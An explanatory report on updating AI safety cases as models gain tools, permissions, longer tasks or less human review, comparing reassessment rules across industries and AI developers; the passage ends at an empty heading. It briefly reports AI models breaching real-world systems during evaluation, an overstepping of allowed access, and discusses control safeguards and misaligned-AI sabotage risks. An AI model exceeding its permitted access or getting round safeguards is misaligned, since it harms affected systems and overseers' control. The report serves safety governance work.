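# Updating a safety case when an AI system is given more autonomy

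## What a safety case is and what an increment of autonomy changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since been taken up in the car industry, health care and high-rise building safety. Developers had previously followed fixed design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the move away from these rules to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that the rules gave developers little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. Under a safety case, a system is considered unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

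Frontier AI developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to borrow the safety case method. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention it in their safety policies. But a company may approve an AI system for one use and later give it a web browser, let it work through the night, or stop checking each of its actions. Each of these changes is an increment of autonomy, a defined step that allows the system to do more without a person. After such a change, the existing safety case no longer describes the system the company runs. The company can then rebuild the whole argument or add an argument that covers only what changed.

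### The parts of the argument

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective has to be specific enough that a system could clearly fail to meet it. In their sketch of a case for a frontier model, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope records the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. These conditions are part of what the developer asserts. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, given in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), ends with the words "for a given application in a given environment".

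Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is the reference for it. A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. The top goal is the overall claim of safety, and the goals below it are sub-claims. A parallelogram, called a strategy, explains how a set of sub-claims supports the claim above them. A circle, called a solution, points to an item of evidence. Context elements state the conditions in which a claim is meant to apply. An oval marked A is an assumption, a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and an oval marked J is a justification, the author's reason for thinking a step acceptable. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context.

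Suppose an AI coding agent writes changes to a company's software, and a person approves each change before it takes effect. The top goal might be that the agent causes no serious outage or data leak while it works on the company's internal code. The strategy is to consider each route by which the agent could cause harm, which gives two sub-goals: reviewers reject harmful changes, and the agent can reach the live system only through a reviewer. To support the first, the company slipped faulty changes into the review queue and counted how many the reviewers caught. An audit of the agent's account supports the second. The context lists the agent's tools and notes that its tasks take under an hour. One untested assumption is that reviewers still read carefully late on a Friday.

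Two rules of the notation matter when something changes. The diagram may contain no loops, so a claim can't end up supporting itself. Context attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so editing one line of context near the top can affect every claim and test below it, including tests nobody thought were about that line. The diagram records only what its author asserts, and SCSC points out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

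### Four kinds of increment

An AI system can gain autonomy through a new tool, a wider permission, a longer task or less human review. Changing the model itself is different, because new weights (the numbers a model learns in training) put in doubt everything the developer has measured about what the model can do and tends to do. An increment of autonomy leaves the weights unchanged, so the old measurements still hold, but only for the conditions in which they were taken.

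The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) lists three ways in which a part of a system can lose its assurance: someone alters the part, its surroundings move outside the range for which its specification was valid, or the changed system requires more of it than before. Only the first involves a change to the part itself. When an AI model is given more autonomy, the second or third usually applies, and often both do.

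A new tool changes what an AI system can do. Earlier tests measured the model's abilities with the tools it had at the time, and a task it failed when working from memory may be easy once it can search the web and run code. The list of possible harms also grows. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the move from chatbots to persistent agents, contrasts a chatbot's harmful text with the leaked data, overwritten files and unauthorized decisions that can result when an agent has access to files and terminals. A safety case which argues that every identified hazard has been dealt with then fails, even if all its evidence is correct, because its list of hazards is incomplete. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI), the changes that oblige a developer to update its safety report on a model include access to additional tools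 as well as further training.

A wider permission lets an AI system do more with the same tool, such as write to a database it could previously only read. The model may be no more likely to make a mistake, but a mistake can now do more harm. The change weakens evidence about containment most, because that evidence describes the old boundary. Similarly, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how content stored in an agent can gain authority by moving into a new role, even when its wording stays the same. Unchanged content is therefore not necessarily safe to reuse.

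Longer tasks are riskier partly because they give an agent more chances to make a serious error. If each action carries an independent chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in ten thousand, that chance is about 1% for a task of 100 actions and about 39% for a task of 5,000. Real errors are not independent, since an agent may catch its own mistake or build on it for hours, so the formula shows only that results from a short test should not be assumed to hold for a long task. Memory can also add risk. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that agents that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks became easier to attack on later high-risk ones. Those agents modify themselves as they work, so the finding may not apply to a system that starts every task with a blank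 memory.

Reducing human review seems to have the most obvious effect of any increment, because the safety case can no longer claim that the removed reviewers will catch problems. But it also requires the model itself to be safer. Suppose reviewers have been catching nine in ten harmful actions and the developer removes them. To keep the overall risk the same, the model must now produce a tenth as many harmful actions as before. Earlier tests were not designed to show that it does, because the model didn't need to be that safe when its actions were reviewed.

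### What the increments put under strain

In a frontier AI safety case, the developer usually bases the main claim on an argument that the model cannot do the harm, that it is not disposed to, or that something would stop it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls these arguments inability, trustworthiness and control, and adds a fourth, deference to credible AI advisers, for systems that people can no longer judge unaided. It also spells out the premises behind these arguments, and an increment of autonomy can undermine those premises.

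For an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how the harm could happen and designs easier stand-in tasks that any model capable of the harm should manage. The model must fail these tasks even after training aimed at passing them, and must keep failing them for as long as it is in use. For a control argument, the developer has to show that the safeguards restrict the system and that neither the model nor its users can get round them. A trustworthiness argument requires reliable tests of the model's behavior in a wide variety of circumstances, and some reason to expect the same behavior in use. Clymer and colleagues warn that this expectation could fail because conditions in use may differ from those in testing, and because inputs too rare to appear in a test may still appear in use.

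Judged by those premises, the increments fall unevenly:

| Increment | Cannot do the harm | Is not disposed to | Would be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | Heavy strain if testers used only the old tools | Some: new situations, no test results for them | Heavy if no safeguard covers the tool |
| Wider permission | Little if testers assumed full access, heavy if not | Some: the first real chance to do serious harm | Heavy: the old limit was often the safeguard |
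| Longer task | Heavy if tests had a short time limit | Heavy: more rare inputs, more drift | Some: more actions between checks |
| Less human review | None directly | None directly, but more now depends on it | Heavy: a safeguard has gone |

The "if" clauses in the inability column matter because inability can be shown in a stronger or weaker sense. Clymer and colleagues require that the model be incapable of the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A developer who has shown this can grant permissions and remove reviewers without reopening the claim, because the testers already assumed the worst. If the developer tested the model only in its current setup, the claim is much weaker, and every increment except less review could undermine it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch falls between the two. It allows in advance for a year's expected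 improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond those buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability while models are weak, then on control, and later on trustworthiness as models grow stronger. So the systems most likely to receive more autonomy have safety cases that depend on control and trustworthiness, the two claims that added autonomy affects most.

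### Arguing only the difference

The baseline is the last version of the system for which assessors examined the whole safety case, which may not be the version most recently in use. The Civil Aviation Authority excludes brief transitional stages that ran on weak assurance, for instance to collect performance data. By the same reasoning, a two-week pilot of an AI agent is not a baseline. A baseline can also become outdated. *ARC-2* (2026) is a scheme for continuously checking autonomous systems against a certified reference. It calls for recertification or a revised operating domain when the operating environment has drifted too far from the one at certification, because comparison with the old baseline is then no longer very informative.

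In a delta safety case, the developer argues only about what a change alters and relies on the baseline safety case for the rest. The term has no standard definition, and engineers mostly use only parts of the idea. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), which covers firms that build safety-critical products in short development cycles, sets a goal of "delta analysis" and "safety arguments about deltas". Elsewhere, "delta" refers only to a view of what changed. The software tool in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) draws a "delta tree" of the requirements, code and tests that engineers have added, deleted or modified since an earlier baseline, but engineers must still make the safety argument themselves.

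The nearest official counterpart is the Civil Aviation Authority's "change safety case", which the regulator treats as a notional amendment to the safety case for the whole operation. It covers the parts that a change alters or affects, while an existing approval covers the service as it was before. A service provider must write one even when only the environment around its equipment has changed. The provider must also set measurable limits so that monitoring can later show whether the prediction of safety was right.

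The case for arguing only what has changed is mostly that it saves work, but requiring a full rebuild can also affect safety. Weits and Stanghellini, in *Misuse of safety cases*, describe railway signalling, where any change after approval invalidates the safety case unless assessment starts again or engineers can show that the change is insignificant. Since that is hard to show, the prudent reaction is to leave the system alone. In one of their examples, a minor error in a distance calculation led to a restriction on how operators could cancel a route by hand, and the restriction stayed for a long time because the project chose not to update the approved version. Security fixes can be delayed for the same reason. They admit to simplifying and even exaggerating their examples, so these illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. An AI developer who had to rebuild the whole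 case at every increment of autonomy could also avoid the work by calling the increment too small to count.

A developer can revise the existing document and still have to repeat all the work behind it. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, the updated report includes a changelog, but the developer must run the full risk assessment again. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

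A developer writing a delta safety case may draw the difference too narrowly. Claims, evidence and assumptions depend on one another, and *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* warns that "seemingly-minor changes may have a major impact" on the argument. Poor records add to the risk, because if nobody wrote down the context of a claim, finding out whether a change affects it takes what *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls "detective work". A full rebuild at least gives the developer a second chance to notice a forgotten assumption, while in a delta safety case nobody rereads the parts left outside the difference.

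Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a living document which engineers develop from design through to decommissioning, so it must be revised. But they also object to cutting an AI safety case into separate pieces, such as one for the first stage of training, because the pieces interact and a reader loses sight of the whole. That objection applies fully to a carelessly drawn delta, but less to one whose author has traced the effects of the change through the entire baseline argument and can show where they stop.

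A delta safety case needs a baseline safety case to build on, and a frontier AI system may not have one. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knew how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases were out of reach. Developers have partial arguments, which are strongest where the model is plainly too weak to do the harm. A delta safety case built on one of these has the same gaps, and an increment of autonomy may expose them for the first time.

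## Rules for deciding how much of an approval a change reopens

Before a developer can write a delta safety case, someone has to decide how much of the baseline the change reopens. Regulators and standards bodies in aviation, medical devices and cars have written rules for that decision, and AI developers and lawmakers have recently added some. In each field, the maker describes the change and answers set questions about it. The answers determine how much the maker must reassess and whether a regulator has to agree. Some questions concern only the product, while others also concern how people use it. Giving an AI system more autonomy mostly changes how it is used. A simple test case is an AI agent that could read a company's customer database and may now also write to it, while its model stays the same.

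### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, divides changes to an approved design into minor and major. Under 14 CFR 21.93, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can make minor changes under a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting data on each one, but each major change needs its own approval.

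The FAA must also decide which version of the safety regulations a change has to meet, since an airliner type can stay in production for half a century while the regulations get stricter. Under the Changed Product Rule (14 CFR 21.101), the change and every area it affects must normally meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may use older regulations if the FAA finds the change not significant. Even for a significant change, it may use them in areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer regulation would add little safety or be impractical. Boeing's 737 MAX flew under an amended version of a type certificate from the 1960s. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that practically the whole product must be investigated again.

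The FAA automatically treats a change as significant if the product loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. It must also consider the change together with earlier relevant ones, which should stop a manufacturer from splitting a large change into small ones. The condition about assumptions applies best to AI. In the database example, the model is unchanged, but if the original assessment assumed that the agent could not alter customer records, that assumption is now false.

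Engineers sort software changes using a change impact analysis, a search for every requirement, claim and piece of evidence that a change may affect. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to the agency's own staff that it has since replaced, set out the steps. The manufacturer traces the change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests, to find which tests it must rerun. It then looks for indirect effects on spare memory and processing time, data flow between components, and the partitions that protect components from one another. The analysis also covers changes to the compiler and other development software.

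Next, the manufacturer works out whether the change could make operation less safe. The FAA's warning signs include altered hazards, reduced safety margins, new crew procedures and a heavier workload for pilots. Some have numeric thresholds, such as less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time left in reserve. The signs about crews matter for AI because they concern the people who work with the software. For example, a developer can increase reviewers' workload without changing the model by asking the same reviewers to check three times as many agent actions.

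Whether a change is minor doesn't depend only on how many lines of code it alters. The FAA said that adding an output interface might be minor, as might adding a control setting within a range that engineers had already tested. Treating a new output interface as minor makes sense for avionics, where engineers specify in advance what the software will send through it. For an AI agent, a new output interface, such as write access to a database, may be the entire hazard. The FAA also ruled out the lighter treatment for systems put to a different use from the approved one and for systems that had caused problems in service.

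Unchanged software can need a fresh assessment too. In the FAA's example, an air data computer approved for piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet is installed unmodified in a corporate jet flying at 50,000 feet. A manufacturer that wants to reuse old evidence in a new project has to show, among other things, that the inputs have equivalent ranges and types, that the software runs on the same kind of computer, and that people use it in the same way. It must also check every open problem report. An AI agent with a new tool would usually fail the input requirement, because its inputs now include whatever the tool returns, and nobody can specify a permitted range for content such as web pages.

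Manufacturers propose how to classify their changes, and the FAA or its delegate has to agree, either to the classification of the individual change or to the manufacturer's general procedure for classifying changes. Equipment with a change that the manufacturer considered minor was not to go into a flying aircraft before that agreement.

The FAA's optional guidance, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), has a shorter checklist. The engineer first identifies the baseline release, then lists the problems to fix and the functions to add or switch on. One entry is configuration data, "especially when activating or deactivating functions". This is aviation's closest match to an AI permission, which may be a single line in a settings file. The checklist's entry for tools covers the programs engineers use to build and test the software, not tools given to an AI agent,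 such as a web browser.

For whole aircraft systems, engineers follow ARP4754, an industry guideline that SAE International revised as ARP4754B in 2023. The guideline has traditionally separated four kinds of modification: adding a function to the aircraft, replacing one system with another, adapting a system to a different aircraft, and modifying a system without adding a function. Under these categories, giving an AI system write access counts as adding a function, even if it takes little code. Engineers would revisit the hazard assessment for the whole aircraft after adding a function, because a new function can fail in ways that component tests were not designed to detect.

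### Medical software

A medical device maker in the US often brings a device to market through a 510(k), a submission showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In 2017 the FDA published guidance that breaks this test into questions about software changes.

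A medical device maker does not need a new FDA submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, or that only returns the device to its cleared specification. The maker assesses the risks of any other change. The change probably needs a new 510(k) submission if it creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control, or if it requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm. The maker also has to consider whether the change could significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use. If none of this applies, the maker records its reasoning and goes ahead with the change. The FDA can also approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

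Suppose a program proposes a dose of insulin and a nurse confirms it before the pump delivers it. The maker now wants the pump to deliver the proposed dose without confirmation. The nurse was the safeguard against a wrong dose, so the change leaves a risk of serious harm that the cleared device used to control. Because the questions are about what could happen to the patient, the maker needs a new 510(k), even though the calculation is the same and the new code may be trivial.

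The exemption for security fixes deals with one of Weits and Stanghellini's complaints about railway signalling, that engineers put such fixes off because of the burden of reassessment. Under the guidance, a maker compares the changed device with the one the FDA most recently cleared, even if it has shipped several versions since. The weakness is that the maker answers the questions itself, and the FDA may see the answers only at an inspection or after something has gone wrong.

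### Cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls for the manufacturer to determine at the start of each project whether the item (a system that performs a function of the vehicle) is new, is a modification of an existing item, or is an existing item in a modified environment. A new item goes through the whole safety process. In the other two cases, the manufacturer carries out an impact analysis to describe the differences, work out what they mean for safety, and identify the documents and tests it must redo. It can leave out the rest if it records why.

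ISO 26262 has a separate category for an unchanged product in a new environment. The environment includes the driving situations the product will face, its connections to other systems and its place in the vehicle. A manufacturer that moves a braking controller from a small car to a heavy van must still analyze the impact of the move, even if the software stays the same. An AI agent is in a similar position when it gains new write access or moves from an isolated test server to a company's live systems.

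For AI, ISO 26262 is a better guide to when an analysis is due than to what the analysis should look for. The standard covers hazards from malfunctions, in which a part fails to do what its designers specified. An AI model can cause harm with every component in working order, by misreading an instruction or pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, has the most explicit rules on when to reassess. Anthropic used to set numerical triggers for reassessment. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective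 compute (a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The current rules depend on judgments about capability and risk.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of any model it releases that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has analyzed. This rule on internal models covers only sabotage by a misaligned AI system in a high-stakes setting and the automation of research and development.

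Giving an existing model write access would probably trigger neither rule. The rule on releases wouldn't apply because the model is no more capable than before. The rule on internal models depends on risk, which does rise with access. Anthropic's description of the sabotage threat is about systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets". But the comparison is with all models already analyzed, including this one, and on a literal reading a model can't be riskier than itself. Anthropic could instead compare the model's current risk with its risk when last analyzed, which would better fit the rule's apparent purpose, but the wording doesn't require this.

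A Risk Report has to cover internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports, and Anthropic commits to including at least any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Doing this work without human supervision is therefore enough to bring a model into scope. The commitment applies to the next regular report, but Anthropic does not repeat it for the 30-day analysis, even though the two tests are worded almost identically. Anthropic also does not define "fully autonomous research", so a model that does nine tenths of a research program while a person approves an occasional step might not qualify.

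A cut in human review falls under a separate commitment. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The public learns of a change only after it is made. Reports can be six months apart, and each may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic removed a safeguard just after a report's cut-off date, readers might not learn of it for about seven months.

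### The EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers more kinds of change. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks is materially undermined. Besides new tools and further training, the examples include more computing power when the model runs and a material change in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems". Giving the model write access to a database would fit the last example. "Use" includes the developer's own use, so the rule still applies if the work moves inside the company.

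The Code's list of "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" also includes the level of human oversight, with the degree of the model's autonomy as an example. Affordances are roughly what a model's setup lets it do, and a material change in them is one of the stated grounds for an update. These grounds are only examples, so the general test would still apply if a developer argued that oversight is one of the other risk sources on the list and not an affordance.

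The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* counts copies of a model that have different tools or safeguards as different versions. Giving a model more autonomy can therefore create a new version even if the weights stay the same, so a developer would have difficulty arguing that it has not changed the model.

The full risk assessment that comes with an update resembles a delta safety case in that the developer need not duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The developer still goes through all the steps: it identifies the risks, analyzes them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. The drafters don't explain how a developer should establish which parts of earlier assessments are still appropriate. Aviation uses change impact analysis for this.

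Timing is the weak point for internal agents. Developers must finish the assessment in advance only for deliberate changes that reach the market. Otherwise, they have "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update. A company could therefore give its own research agent access to its training systems and complete the analysis after the agent has started work, without breaking the rules. Lighter tests might come sooner, since developers must run them at trigger points they choose, which they may define by affordances.

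The Code has a shortcut for models that resemble one already assessed. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
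- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. In return, it can skip the independent outside evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that apply to its most capable models.

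These conditions handle the database example well. The model with write access would get the same benchmark scores as the model without it, so a rule based on scores alone would let it through. The conditions on new routes to harm and on affordances should stop it, if someone looks for the difference. The conditions are weaker on the reference model. It must normally have been through the full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025 can be the reference without one if the developer has sufficient knowledge of it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

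Developers must meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, but following the Code is voluntary, and they can show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce those obligations, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

### California, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

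California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act doesn't define substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. A developer could count new tools and permissions as substantial modifications, or count only further training.

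SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so giving an agent inside the company a new permission does not require a transparency report. Large developers must still assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. An internal change is covered in the next scheduled summary, as it is with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

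OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organized around what a model can do in fields such as biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A system with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The framework also applies to an existing model, even an unchanged one, if a significant change in deployment conditions means the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. This rule is close to the right test for a delta safety case, which is whether the old evidence still covers the new situation.

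OpenAI is changing its safety rules. In May, it published a separate framework for its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept the older one as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), published in August, describes OpenAI's plans after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluation. These breaches happened before any launch, so a review timed for launch would have come too late. Testers had given the models enough freedom to do damage while still finding out what the models could do.

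Google DeepMind bases its process on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would make a model with such capabilities generally available only after a company governance body had approved a safety case, and that it would keep the case under review after deployment. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the levels for machine-learning research. The extension takes account of where a model works as well as what it can do, but only once the model has reached those levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, kept capability levels at its center. A model below them has no safety case to reopen, so it can gain permissions without a safety case review.

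### A new permission for an unchanged model

The table shows how each set of rules would treat the database example, in which the model is the same and only its access has grown.

| Rules | Does write access reopen the assessment? | When is the work due? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA software rules (2003) | Yes, if the use is significantly different | Before installation |
| FDA 510(k) guidance | Yes, if it adds an uncontrolled risk of serious harm or affects the intended use | Before sale |
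| ISO 26262 | Yes, as an existing item in a modified environment | At the start of the project |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the change is material | Before release, or within a reasonable time if internal |
| Anthropic | Probably not, apart from large-scale, fully autonomous research | In the next Risk Report |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's own definition includes it | By deployment |
| OpenAI | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Before deployment |
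| Google DeepMind | Not by itself, because reviews start from capability levels | Before external launch or large-scale internal research use |

Anthropic's off-cycle analyses and Google DeepMind's capability levels mostly address new models, not new permissions. OpenAI's framework takes more account of new permissions, and the EU Code covers them. All three companies have signed the Code, so it covers much of what their own policies leave out, but it does this through a report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

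There is a reasonable case for tying reassessment to changes in capability rather than permissions. Permissions change all the time, and a company that had to reassess after every change might do all the assessments badly. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments in 2024, it explained that a three-month cycle had pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A capability trigger is also sufficient where the developer has shown that a model could not cause the harm even with full access.

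That defense weakens as models improve. Once a developer relies on restricted access and human review, the permissions are part of the safety argument, so a trigger that ignores them misses changes to that argument. The burden of frequent reviews justifies starting with a quick check and doing a full assessment only where needed, which is how the FDA and the FAA already handle small changes, but it doesn't justify leaving permissions out of the trigger.

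Customers grant many of the permissions, and a business that connects a model to its payment system may never tell the developer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the model's developer to update the report, and the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the change. In aviation, the company that installs the old computer in the new jet has to seek approval for the installation, but the Code places no equivalent duty on the company that connects the model.

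Even a well-chosen trigger depends on who decides whether a model or a change has met it. Aviation gives the regulator a say in the classification. AI developers mostly classify their own models and changes, and a critic writing in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company's framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability. Outside reviewers can reach a different answer from the same evidence. METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

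Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated-research threshold in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible. Under Anthropic's policy, however, a heavily redacted Risk Report automatically gets an outside review only if it covers a model that the company concludes has itself crossed the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, and that review may be private. On a literal reading, Anthropic can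 therefore announce that it has met the threshold without having any model that makes a review automatic.

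## Tracing a change through the argument

Once a developer knows that a change reopens the safety case, someone has to find the claims and evidence it affects. One method for this is specified line by line. It is GSN-IA (short for GSN Impact Assessment), an algorithm for car software that Kokaly, Salay and colleagues presented in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (2017). It gives every element of a safety case one of three labels:

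- **Revise**: the wording may have to change, because it refers to a part of the system that has changed.
- **Recheck**: the wording can stay, but an engineer must find out whether the claim is still true or the evidence still valid.
- **Reuse**: the change does not affect the element.

Suppose a safety case for a car's sliding door claims that the door opens when a function called RequestDoorOpen runs and the car is going no faster than 15 km/h. If engineers rename the function, the claim refers to something that no longer exists, so they must revise the claim and then recheck it. If they change something else that affects how the door opens, the claim still makes sense but may be false, so they must recheck it.

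### The algorithm step by step

GSN-IA starts from design models of the old system, S, and the new system, S′, with lists of the elements that engineers have added, deleted and modified. It also needs the safety case, A, and a set of traceability links, R. Each link connects a part of the system to a safety case element that refers to it. Finally, it needs slicers, programs that take some elements of a model and return everything those elements may affect. The algorithm then runs as follows:

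1. Keep the links in R that still hold in the new system. Call these R′.
2. Slice S, starting from the deleted and modified elements, to find the affected parts of the old system.
3. Slice S′, starting from the added and modified elements, to find the affected parts of the new system.
4. Follow R from the affected old parts, and R′ from the affected new parts, into the safety case. Put every element reached on the recheck list.
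5. Follow R from the deleted elements alone. Put every element reached on the revise list.
6. From each element on the revise list, move one step to its neighbors in the argument and add them to the recheck list. A goal's neighbors are the goals, strategies and evidence attached to it. For a line of context, they include everything that inherits it.
7. From everything on the recheck list, move upward, from evidence to the goal it supports and from sub-goal to goal, until the list stops growing.
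8. Label the revise list "revise", the rest of the recheck list "recheck", and everything else "reuse".

The published versions differ on step 5. The text of a later thesis, *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems* (Kokaly, 2019), traces both deleted and modified elements to the revise list, but its pseudocode traces only deleted ones. This matters for AI permissions because widening a permission modifies an existing element. If a safety case claims that an agent has read-only access to a database and the agent gains write access, the pseudocode labels the claim "recheck", although the claim is now false. An engineer who did the recheck would notice, so the main problem is a misleading estimate of the work.

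### A change to a lane-management system

*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021) works through a small part of a lane-management system, which warns drivers who drift out of their lane and can steer the car back. The paper prints every intermediate result. Its system model has five components: Alarm, UserInterface, Audio, Visual and LaneDepartureWarningSystem. The matching part of the safety case has ten elements. Links run from Visual to goals G19 and G20, and from Audio to G18 and G20.

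Engineers modify Visual, the component that shows warnings on a display. Slicing the old and new systems returns Visual, Alarm and LaneDepartureWarningSystem. Only Visual is linked to the safety case, so step 4 puts G19 and G20 on the recheck list. The revise list stays empty because the engineers deleted nothing. Tracing the change through the argument adds three items of evidence, Sn4, Sn11 and Sn18, to the recheck list. That leaves five elements to recheck and five to reuse.

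Shahin and colleagues designed their version for families of products, so it also records which products need each recheck. For example, cars without the visual warning need none. An AI developer whose customers run the same model with different tools could use this to limit rechecks to customers who have the new tool.

Kokaly ran the method on a larger version of the system, with nine design models and a safety case of 100 elements. The table shows how many elements received each label after four changes.

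| Change | Revise | Recheck | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audible alarm | 4 | 10 | 86 |
| Modify path prediction | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Modify how lane centering turns off | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Modify how lane keeping turns off | 0 | 28 | 72 |

The path-prediction component had no links to the safety case, so an engineer searching the case for claims about it would have found none. But slicing showed that it affected components that did have links. Changing it put more of the safety case in doubt than removing the alarm did.

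Kokaly estimates that the method cut the work by 72% to 82%, counting two units of effort for a revision and one for a recheck. The baseline is an engineer who rechecks all 100 elements, which Kokaly concedes is a worst case. Kokaly also drew the links by hand and included only the apparent ones, so some elements may be labeled "reuse" because a link is missing. No expert independently analyzed the same changes, so the study shows how much of the safety case the algorithm leaves unchanged but not whether those parts needed changes.

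### How a claim can wrongly get the label "reuse"

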